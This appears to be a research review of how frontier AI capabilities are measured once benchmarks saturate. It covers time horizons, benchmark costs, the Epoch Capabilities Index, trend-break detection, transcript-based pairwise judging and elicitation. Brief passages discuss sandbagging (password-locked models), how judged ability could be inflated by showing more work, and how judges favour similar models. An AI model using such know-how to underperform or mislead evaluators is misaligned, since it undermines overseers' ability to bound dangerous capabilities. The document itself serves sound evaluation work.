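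Tasks that nobody could do can also greatly lower an 80% horizon on real work, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On the curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, this lowers the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 7. The 15% is invented, but the example shows that impossible tasks could explain a large part of a thirtyfold gap even if the model's ability were the same.

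The shorter figure may be the right one for a company deciding what to delegate, since its employees do make impossible requests, but the longer one is more relevant to an overseer worried about what a model could do under good conditions.

### The cost of longer tests

The obvious remedy for a saturated suite is to add longer tasks. Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, worked out what this would cost in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. To time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would need

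50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialists' work. Chan expects the bill to exceed a million dollars easily, before counting the cost of writing the tasks. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial with software developers, 3,200 hours would cost $480,000. If half of all attempts failed after just as many hours, the total would reach $960,000. In 2024, by comparison, many academics found it shocking that GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, had cost about a hundred thousand dollars.

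That money would not buy much precision. Suppose a model's horizon is exactly 32 hours and the slope of its curve is known to be 0.6. Results on 50 independent 32-hour tasks would still give a 95% interval of about 13 to 80 hours. More uniform tasks might give a steeper curve and a narrower interval, but the result would then apply to a narrower range of work.

Time is the other constraint. If METR took nine months to write, check and time the new tasks, horizons that doubled every 3.6 months would grow nearly sixfold before the suite was ready. Paying more people to work in parallel can shorten the wait, but timing a 32-hour task still requires someone to work on it for about 32 hours.

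### Whether fixed tests can still set an upper bound

Chan concludes that fixed benchmarks are losing their ability to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Chan expects that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in the strongest models. The alternatives also have weaknesses. Trials take months, forecasters may know too little, and outsiders may distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

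Hard tasks are arguably still plentiful, but those that a computer can score cheaply have run out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its combined index of benchmarks. Organisations already have such tasks and employ people who can judge the results. A commenter on Chan's essay similarly suggested running a pilot study on real work that needs doing anyway.

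A developer can also set an upper bound on a model's capabilities without testing everything. To automate AI research completely, a model has to manage every essential part of it. If it consistently fails to design useful evaluations, a developer can argue that it isn't ready to do the whole job, however well it writes code. METR's judgement-heavy tasks offer this kind of evidence.

This reply works better for some dangers than for others. A model that fails at one part of research can still greatly speed up the rest while people do that part themselves. Someone planning a cyberattack could also supply the one step the model gets wrong. The improvement on METR's evaluation design tasks within a year suggests that the bound may also be short-lived.

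Small numbers of tasks also limit human grading. Judges can grade perhaps dozens of long pieces of work, and a model that fails all 20 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. A success rate that high could be enough for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts.

Even a perfect test would not resolve Chan's deepest concern. The search for an upper bound assumes that the models are below the dangerous level, which may eventually stop being true. An accurate benchmark would then give a developer a reason to hold the model back, but only if the developer had decided beforehand which result would stop a release.

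## Combining many tests into one capability scale

One response to saturation is to combine easy and hard benchmarks into a scale that covers a wider range of ability. But hardly any model has scores on both kinds. Developers stop running tests that have become too easy, and few people go back to run new tests on old models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for comparing models. Epoch AI now uses it to produce a public score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the score can compare two models that have never been run on the same test.

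### Linking an easy test to a hard one

The method uses the IRT curve, but with a model's average score on a whole test in place of its chance of success on one task. Running the curve backwards turns a score into a distance:

ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In this invented example, every test has a slope of 1 and no model has taken all three:

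| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | not taken |
| Model B | not taken | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 100% | 100% |

The zero point is arbitrary, so the easy test can be set at 0. Model A scored 73% on the easy test, which places it one unit higher, at 1. It scored 27% on the medium test, which places that test one unit above A, at 2. By the same steps, Model B is at 3 and the hard test is at 4. The hard test is therefore four units harder than the easy one, although no model took both. The curve also predicts unmeasured scores. A should get about 5% on the hard test, and B about 95% on the easy one.

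Model C is clearly better than B, but researchers can't tell from its scores by how much. An ability of 10 predicts a score of 99.75% on the hard test, and an ability of 14 predicts 99.995%. Every further increase fits the perfect scores slightly better, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. Researchers could force a finite estimate by recording 100% as a slightly lower score, but the estimate would depend on the score they chose. Using the hard test alone, recording 99.9% would put C at 10.9, and recording 99% would put it at 8.6.

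### Fitting the real scale

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairings. They left out models with three or fewer scores because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes can reproduce every score exactly, because a model may be better at coding, for example, than its results in other subjects suggest. A computer therefore adjusts all these values together to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty to discourage extreme values.

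Someone still has to choose the scale's zero and unit, because doubling every distance and halving every slope would predict the same scores. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Benchmarks of equal difficulty can differ greatly in how sharply they separate models. On the ECI scale, WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 for the same improvement on ARC-AGI.

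The public index gives a 90% range for every model except the two that define the scale. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. The best models had recently been gaining 14 points a year, so this range covers more than five months of progress. A model's score can also change after its release, because each new result alters the joint fit. GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 to 153.3 between two versions of Epoch's data.

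Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to keep out models like C. The rule is sensible, but it could exclude a new model just when its jump is largest. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that each benchmark measures the index precisely only over a limited range, so even a scale with no fixed maximum depends on a supply of hard tests.

### How much one number leaves out

Using one number for capability assumes that a model which is better at one thing is usually better at others, which is roughly true. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' fit explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

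Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers were inflating the scale by training for well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks developers report than on comparable ones they don't. The gap equals two or three months of progress and could easily have arisen by chance.

Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it was about 1.6 times as large on this scale. Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 felt like a smaller step because many notable models had been released since GPT-4. Their estimates for early models are also unreliable because those models have few scores.

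### Finding a break in a trend

Once every model has a position on the scale, an analyst can plot ability against release date and look for a change in pace. Ho and colleagues used only models that were the best available at release. They fitted two straight lines joined at a break, used a computer to locate the break, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They counted a ratio of at least 2 as an acceleration.

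To test the method, they simulated a decade of results for about 600 models and 30 benchmarks, with a sudden acceleration partway through. When the acceleration affected every model and the noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none.

With so many false alarms, one alarm should not change an observer's mind very much. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that progress has sped up, and that the method never misses a real acceleration. After an alarm, the probability is:

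0.3 / (0.3 + 0.38 × 0.7) ≈ 53%

Ho and colleagues accordingly recommend using alarms as a reason to investigate further.

In the real data, they found a break in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, which is just under their threshold. An Epoch AI analysis found a similar acceleration of 90% in the public index in the same month, and one of 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

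### What sped up and what did not

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later results. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it is flexible enough to fit the early data.

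The first three measures had accelerated. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change.

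Three of the four measures show progress speeding up, but they are weaker evidence of a general acceleration than three independent measures would be. The mathematics index and the ECI share several tests, and all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. There is good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but much weaker evidence that it did in work that computers cannot score.

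### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used a version of the index to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. Anthropic combined its own results, mostly from internal benchmarks, with Epoch's public data to place about 300 models on one scale. Few models and tests linked the two sets of data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

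On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 153 in early February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later. At the earlier rate, a gain of 8 points would have taken about six months. Anthropic then tried placing the break in the trend at different models:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
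| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

The two estimates differ so much because very few models came after either break. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later trend depends on a single jump over two months. Moving the break to Opus 4.5 averages that jump with the ordinary progress of the preceding winter. Simply dividing 8 points by two months gives 48 points a year, about three times the old rate.

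A short period also magnifies errors. If Mythos Preview's score were wrong by 3 points, its rate of gain since Opus 4.6 would change by 18 points a year, which is more than the earlier trend. Over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, the same error would change the rate by only 8 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the simple rate would have been 32 points a year instead of 48.

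The score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got a wide range of scores. Refitting can show how much the score depends on particular benchmarks, but it cannot reveal a bias that most of them share. Anthropic said its choice of benchmarks was the greatest source of uncertainty.

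Even a perfectly accurate score for Mythos Preview could not have shown whether this was a single step up or the start of faster progress. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line and Opus 4.7, released nine days later, about 1 point above it. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either. These results favour a single step, though neither Opus model was a direct successor to Mythos Preview.

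Epoch's public index gives a similar result. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score in August 2025 reaches 161.8 in early June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released then and closely related to Mythos Preview, scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview would have scored no higher than Fable 5, it was at most about three months ahead of that line in April. It was about five months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models. The jump may have been larger for Anthropic than for the field as a whole, because OpenAI's best models had been scoring higher than Opus 4.6.

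Anthropic attributed the jump to advances its human researchers made without significant help from AI. It considered further details too sensitive to publish but shared them with outside reviewers.

### Other measurements of the same model

Different ways of converting the jump into a time horizon could give very different answers. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared capability scores with METR's time horizons for 19 models and predicted a horizon of 16 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 8 points would raise 12 hours to about 36. If horizons had been doubling every three months and growth then sped up 4.28-fold, 12 hours would become about 87 after two months. METR could not tell which answer was right because its tasks could not reliably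 measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cybersecurity tests gave clearer evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead.

Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. *How good is Mythos?*, for example, put Mythos Preview only slightly ahead, with very wide uncertainty, on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and several benchmarks were close to saturated. The gap between the models became clear only after researchers published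 harder tests.

Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack, illustrates the first reason. No model had completed it when *How good is Mythos?* appeared, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, illustrates the second. Anthropic reported a score of 83% for Mythos Preview. Epoch treated the highest achievable score as 95%, because some task descriptions are too vague, but suspected that the true maximum was lower. If it were 84%, Mythos Preview would already be within one percentage point of it.

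Anthropic also asked models to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 trials were far from independent. But it still outperformed earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws, so luck with that pair is unlikely to explain its lead.

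### What the public could see

Most people could not notice the jump because Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners who would use it to secure important software. Epoch's public list of record-setting models omits Mythos Preview, going from GPT-5.4 Pro in March to GPT-5.5 Pro in late April. Outsiders had Anthropic's own results, a few external tests and the partners' reports.

They could also count newly disclosed software flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may partly reflect spending rather than a sudden gain in ability, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched heavily,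 Mythos Preview found only one flaw, which was minor.

Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, with safeguards that complicated testing. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* that it has the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. When a request triggers a safety filter, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its index. A public score can therefore understate what the underlying model can do, particularly in biology and cybersecurity.

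### Whether the units are equal

Calling one jump twice as large as another assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued that no measure of AI capability has such equal units, so existing scales can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are.

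The scale's units are part of the problem because they come from the assumed curve. Under the IRT curve, raising a score from 50% to 73% is the same gain in ability as raising it from 73% to 88%, but nobody has confirmed this by measurement. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well. On that line, the first gain is about 1.5 times the second.

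Different measures also give incompatible sizes for the same capability gain. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by a modest 5 points, while METR's estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. A logarithmic scale avoids this strange result, but using one is itself a decision about how much capability each unit represents.

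Lewis also suspects that changes in the tests explain some of the 2024 acceleration. Benchmarks introduced since then concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Their slopes are also about 1.5 times as steep on average, or about twice as steep when Lewis removed the penalty that keeps the slopes similar. If the fit makes the newer slopes too shallow, it exaggerates recent gains. For example, a rise from 27% to 73% represents two units of ability on a test with a slope of 1, but only one unit if the slope is really 2.

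A rough calculation suggests that the penalty alone cannot explain the whole acceleration. If the newer slopes should be steeper by a factor of 2 instead of 1.5, recent gains are overstated by about a third, and correcting for that would lower the acceleration from 1.95-fold to about 1.5-fold. Epoch's current method estimates the penalty's strength from the data instead of fixing it in advance, and still shows faster progress among reasoning models. But this penalty also pulls the slopes towards one another, so some exaggeration could remain.

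METR's time horizons give less independent support than they seem to, because METR's suite also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones. Lewis thinks the shift from the short tasks to the longer ones may have produced a similar bend in the trend.

### Sizing a jump without equal units

Ho and colleagues found that their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, so it is related to performance on tasks outside the scale. A scale with uneven units could predict time horizons just as well through a suitably curved formula, so this result is not evidence that the scale's units are equal.

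Comparing models released a few months apart and tested on many of the same benchmarks is a better defence, because uneven units should matter less for them. Uneven units matter most when an analyst compares a gain made in 2022 with one made in 2026, using almost entirely different tests. They could explain the jump to Mythos Preview only if the scale were badly stretched between about 153 and 161. That is possible, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure that part of the scale, but it would be a coincidence.

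Another option is to describe a gain by the benchmark scores it predicts. A gain from 145 to 150 on the ECI raises the expected score on ARC-AGI from 48% to 72%, and on WeirdML from 49% to 59%. These predictions would stay the same if Epoch stretched or renumbered its scale. They don't show how much the extra successes matter, but a firm or regulator can judge that for the tasks it cares about.

Analysts can also measure a model's lead by how long competitors take to match it. If nobody matches it for a year, its developer was a year ahead. This requires knowing only which model is better, so the units of the scale do not matter. The result depends on when competitors choose to release their models, and the lead can be measured only after they have caught up. Outsiders also need to be able to test the leading model, and only a few could test Mythos Preview.

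## Reading how models solve easy tasks

Few tests are hard enough to measure the strongest models, but tasks that every strong model solves are plentiful and make up most of ordinary use. Two correct solutions receive the same score, but their transcripts, the full records of each model's reasoning, messages and tool use, may differ greatly. If a better model solves easy tasks in a recognisably better way, transcripts could reveal a gain that scores do not show.

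### Predicting hard results from easy successes

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this idea on past models. The researchers, from LASR Labs and several other institutions, grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. In each of four domains (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), they sampled up to 100 easy questions that the three best older models had all solved. They kept only correct answers, so that no method could use a newer model's failures. The methods had to predict abilities measured on the harder questions.

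The main results cover 16 models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. They include only models with downloadable weights because developers of closed models usually hide the full reasoning. The baseline uses no transcripts.

| Method | What it uses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average ability of the older models | 1.37 |
| Absolute scoring | A language model's rating of one transcript, from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
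| Embeddings | A numerical representation of the transcript's text | 1.01 |
| Surface features | Length, hedging words, number of tool calls and so on | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | A language model's choice between two transcripts | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had a squared error 5.3 times smaller than the baseline's. Its typical error was about half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. Average coding ability rose by about one unit between late 2025 and early 2026, so an error of half a unit is small enough to be useful.

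### Comparing two solutions at a time

The judge is one of the three best older models. It receives the task and two transcripts, is told that both answers are correct, and picks the transcript that seems to have come from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever transcript comes first.

The researchers know the abilities of the older models, so they can measure how strongly the judge's choices depend on ability:

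log odds of choosing A over B = k × (ability of A − ability of B)

Here k is the judge's sensitivity. Suppose comparisons among older models give a k of 0.5, and the judge prefers a new model to an old one of ability 1 in 73% of comparisons. The log odds of that preference are about 1, so the new model's estimated ability is 1 / 0.5 = 2 units higher, at 3. The researchers average many such estimates, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge is more reliable, and pull the result slightly towards the older models' average.

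On one physics question, a weak model recalled the answer as a "classic" result, while a stronger one derived it. The judge preferred the stronger model's transcript regardless of the order in which it saw the two, but gave each a 6 when it rated them separately. It also missed a mistake in the derivation. The judge had rewarded the presence of a derivation without checking that it was sound, so a developer could raise a model's estimated ability just by training it to show more work.

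### Why a lower error can fail a significance test

Absolute scoring, embeddings and surface features all had lower errors than the baseline, but none passed the study's main significance test, which also accounts for each method's margin of error. To estimate that margin, the researchers left out one older model at a time, predicted its ability from the others, and measured how far off the predictions were. They then calculated how much probability each method would have assigned to a new model's true ability.

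Surface features reduced the squared error but on average placed slightly less probability on the true value than the baseline did. An invented example shows this kind of problem. The baseline misses by 1.2 units, and its usual error is 1. Another method misses by only 0.7, but its usual error on older models was 0.3. With eight older models, the study's formula gives the second method about 30% less probability at the true value than the baseline, because a miss of 0.7 is far outside the method's expected range.

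Embeddings and absolute scoring did beat the baseline on a simpler test that compared only squared errors. The stricter test suits safety decisions better, because in those decisions a confident mistake can do more harm than admitting uncertainty.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that AI made no progress in half a year. In the study's overall ability estimates for coding, the average rose from −0.9 in early 2025 to 0.3 in late 2025. Predicting the same rise again would have given 1.5 for every model of early 2026, with a mean squared error of about 0.14. That is an eighth of the error from predicting no rise, and close to the 0.11 that pairwise judging achieved on those models. The comparison is rough, because the overall estimates include the easy questions, but it suggests that reading the transcripts added little to a simple trend line.

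The models of late 2025 provide better evidence that the judge can tell individual models apart. Guessing the group's average coding ability for every model would have given an error of about 0.6, while the judge's error was 0.17. The models of early 2026 were much closer in coding ability, so the judge had smaller differences to detect.

The judge's advantage over the baseline also shrinks when every model can solve the tasks. In the main test, weaker models could fail some of the "easy" questions. When the researchers kept only questions that every older and newer model had solved, the judge's error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. In coding it was still only 19% of the baseline's, but in science it was slightly larger than the baseline's. Everyday requests are probably more like this stricter set.

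### When a new kind of model arrives

The researchers repeated the experiment on earlier models in science and mathematics, for ten tests in all. Pairwise judging did not beat the baseline in four of them: mathematics in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024. Even in the main results, its advantage was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the data. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in the same period. Across all eight, the judges' error was 3.97, slightly worse than the 3.41 of a baseline that assumed no change, even though mathematical ability had jumped.

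The formula helps explain this, because the researchers can estimate k only from older models. If a new kind of model works in a way that makes the judge half as sensitive, a true lead of 4 units will look like 2, or like 0 if the judge can't recognise the new strengths at all. Unfamiliar reasoning text was probably not the whole problem, because removing it still left an error of 3.37. Averaging three judges' predictions reduced the error only from 3.97 to 2.75.

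The method can still work after a large gain in ability. In the main tests, the judge's errors did not grow as new models moved further beyond the best older one. The gap in time between the new models and the reference models mattered more. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025 and 10.39 with reference models from 2023. Predictions for *older* models also got worse as the gap in time grew, which suggests that the errors come from differences in how models work as well as differences in strength.

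Predictions from surface features were even worse for the mathematics of early 2025, with a mean squared error of 578. Some must have been off by more than 20 units, on a scale where all the study's models fell within about seven. These predictions were useless as measurements, but an analyst who saw them would have known that the new models were unlike the old ones. When a method gives absurd answers, or two methods give very different ones, it is sensible to run harder tests at once.

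### What hidden reasoning takes away

To find out which parts of a transcript matter, the researchers removed one kind of content at a time and repeated the pairwise judging on a smaller set of questions:

| Domain | Full transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool use | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | none used | 0.65 |
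| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | none used | 1.32 |

Removing the reasoning from the transcripts significantly increased the judge's error in every domain except mathematics, and in science it left the judge less accurate than the baseline. Removing tool use did so in cybersecurity but not in coding, although tool use makes up about half of the transcripts in both. Removing the model's messages to the user made no significant difference in any domain, so a person who reads only a chatbot's finished answers sees the least informative part of the record.

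A developer can give its own judge a model's complete reasoning, but most outsiders cannot. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that this access is useful because signs of a model's intentions often appear in its reasoning before those intentions affect its actions.

The method can still help when a model's reasoning is hidden. The researchers also tested six closed models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without showing the judge any reasoning. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. But coding is the method's best domain, and the baseline was to assume that these models were only as good as the average open model of late 2025. The result therefore does not show that a judge could have measured the gap between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, another of the six.

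### Length, steps and tidiness

A simpler approach is to measure how much work a model needs to solve a task. Exam designers have long used response times for this, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea in *Latency-Response Theory Model* by combining IRT with the length of a model's reasoning. They tested 138 combinations of model and prompt on four mathematics tests. Stronger models wrote *longer* reasoning. On the three harder tests, including length reduced the average error in predicting a model's other answers from 0.27 to 0.18. Length also clearly separated the models on some questions where correctness hardly did. But the link between length and ability was weakest on the easiest test, and the data included both right and wrong answers.

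Other researchers found no such link on solved tasks. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Laber, Shafi and colleagues gave five related models problems of adjustable size, such as adding a list of numbers. By their measure, the largest model could handle lists about 14 times as long as the smallest could, but its correct solutions were not systematically shorter. One explanation they suggest is that adding a hundred numbers takes a certain number of steps however capable the model is. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports a similar result for models that operate a computer. The three sizes of model took very similar numbers of steps on the tasks that all of them solved.

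*Ring-Zero* (2026) compares five models on competition problems that all of them solved. Its developers' own model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. A better model may therefore write more, less or the same amount. Developers can also change solution length through training, so an unexplained change in length is a reason to investigate but not a measure of capability.

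Comparing attempts across different tasks can even reverse the result. Failed attempts by coding agents tend to be longer than successful ones, but *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that this is partly because the tasks agents fail are harder. On the same task, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

The quality of the work is harder to measure than its length. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) examined 1,136 successful attempts by eight models at fixing software. It classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent succeeded despite retrying blindly, undoing its own progress or failing to check its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Ranking the models by quality instead of success rate moved some by as many as five places, so working tidily is different from being able to solve more problems. The quality score depends partly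 on how closely an attempt resembles other successful ones, and could therefore penalise a much stronger model for finding a new route.

Two models can also succeed equally often but work differently. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of tasks on SWE-bench Verified but divided their time between editing and testing very differently.

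Customer service is closer to ordinary use. *RideWay* (Han, Fang et al., 2026) asked people to compare pairs of successful conversations in which AI agents booked rides. When the conversations differed in number of messages, a score based on the agent's unnecessary messages and tool calls predicted which one people found more efficient 91% of the time. When only the tool calls differed, the score predicted no better than chance. People evidently notice being asked the same thing twice, but agree much less about extra tool calls. The score also has a ceiling, because an agent that matches a human's number of messages and tool calls already gets full marks.

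### From test transcripts to usage logs

The LASR Labs study used benchmark questions with known answers. It did not test pairwise judging on real usage logs, where there are reasons to expect weaker results.

Answers to everyday requests may be too similar for a judge to compare reliably. Suppose a judge prefers the new model's emails 52% of the time when the true rate is 50%. With a k of 0.5, this bias shifts the estimated ability by 0.16 units. If the emails are so alike that k is only 0.05, the same bias shifts it by 1.6 units. Reading more emails would not remove the bias. The study found at least two cases in which adding questions made predictions worse, probably because the judge repeated the same mistake.

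A log also normally contains only one model's answer to each request. To compare two models fairly, a developer would have to rerun users' requests on both and independently check that both succeeded. Leaving that check to the judge would be risky. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language-model judges usually rank strong and weak models correctly, but accept too many wrong answers and favour models similar to themselves.

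Coding sessions are the best place to start because they leave long records and users' tests can often confirm success. In the study, transcripts from coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as those subjects' own transcripts, but science and mathematics transcripts did not predict ability in coding and cybersecurity. Pairwise judging was cheap, at $55 to $105 per half-year of models, and a tenth of the questions was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

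An outside overseer could run a smaller version without any logs by giving old and new public models the same set of solved coding tasks. The overseer would need recent, strong reference models, because removing the strongest ones damaged the predictions most. If the judge found an unusually large difference, the overseer would have good reason to pay for harder tests. The overseer should still run some of these tests even if the judge found no such difference, because relying on a judge's verdict in early 2025 would have meant missing the largest change in the data.

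## Elicitation: testing what a model can do when pushed

When transcripts or usage records suggest that a model has improved, the next step is to give it harder tasks. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had an unclear prompt, lacked a tool it needed or run out of time. *Elicitation* means trying to bring out the model's best performance in order to rule out these other explanations. A model's *elicitation gap* is the difference between its first result and its result after better elicitation.

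A model that fails a test might succeed under conditions the testers didn't try, so its score is a lower bound on its latent capability. Even small changes in conditions can change the result. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The score is no longer a lower bound if the model cheated or saw the answers in training, so testers have to check for both.

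Elicitation should also not give the model the ability being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. This distinction is harder to make for tools and further training, which can add abilities as well as reveal them. It matters less to an overseer worried about misuse, because an attacker can also use tools and further training.

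### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training and sorts them into five types: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

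Researchers had tested the techniques on different benchmarks, so their gains in percentage points were not comparable. Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into the extra training computation ("compute") that would have produced the same improvement. They called this the *compute-equivalent gain* and defined it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
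2. Measure its performance with the technique added.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to reach that higher performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one mathematics experiment, about 200 times as much training compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the model that checks candidate answers raised it by 8 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the better checker was worth

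200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times as much training compute. Other techniques had larger gains:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 times higher |
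| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A scaffold that explores many possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from published papers, which may have used benchmarks chosen to favor their techniques. The measure also becomes enormous wherever extra training compute barely helps. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, it came to 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, which probably reflects the method of estimation more than the technique. If no amount of ordinary training would let a model do a task without tools, the measure is meaningless. The gains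 from several techniques probably can't be multiplied together.

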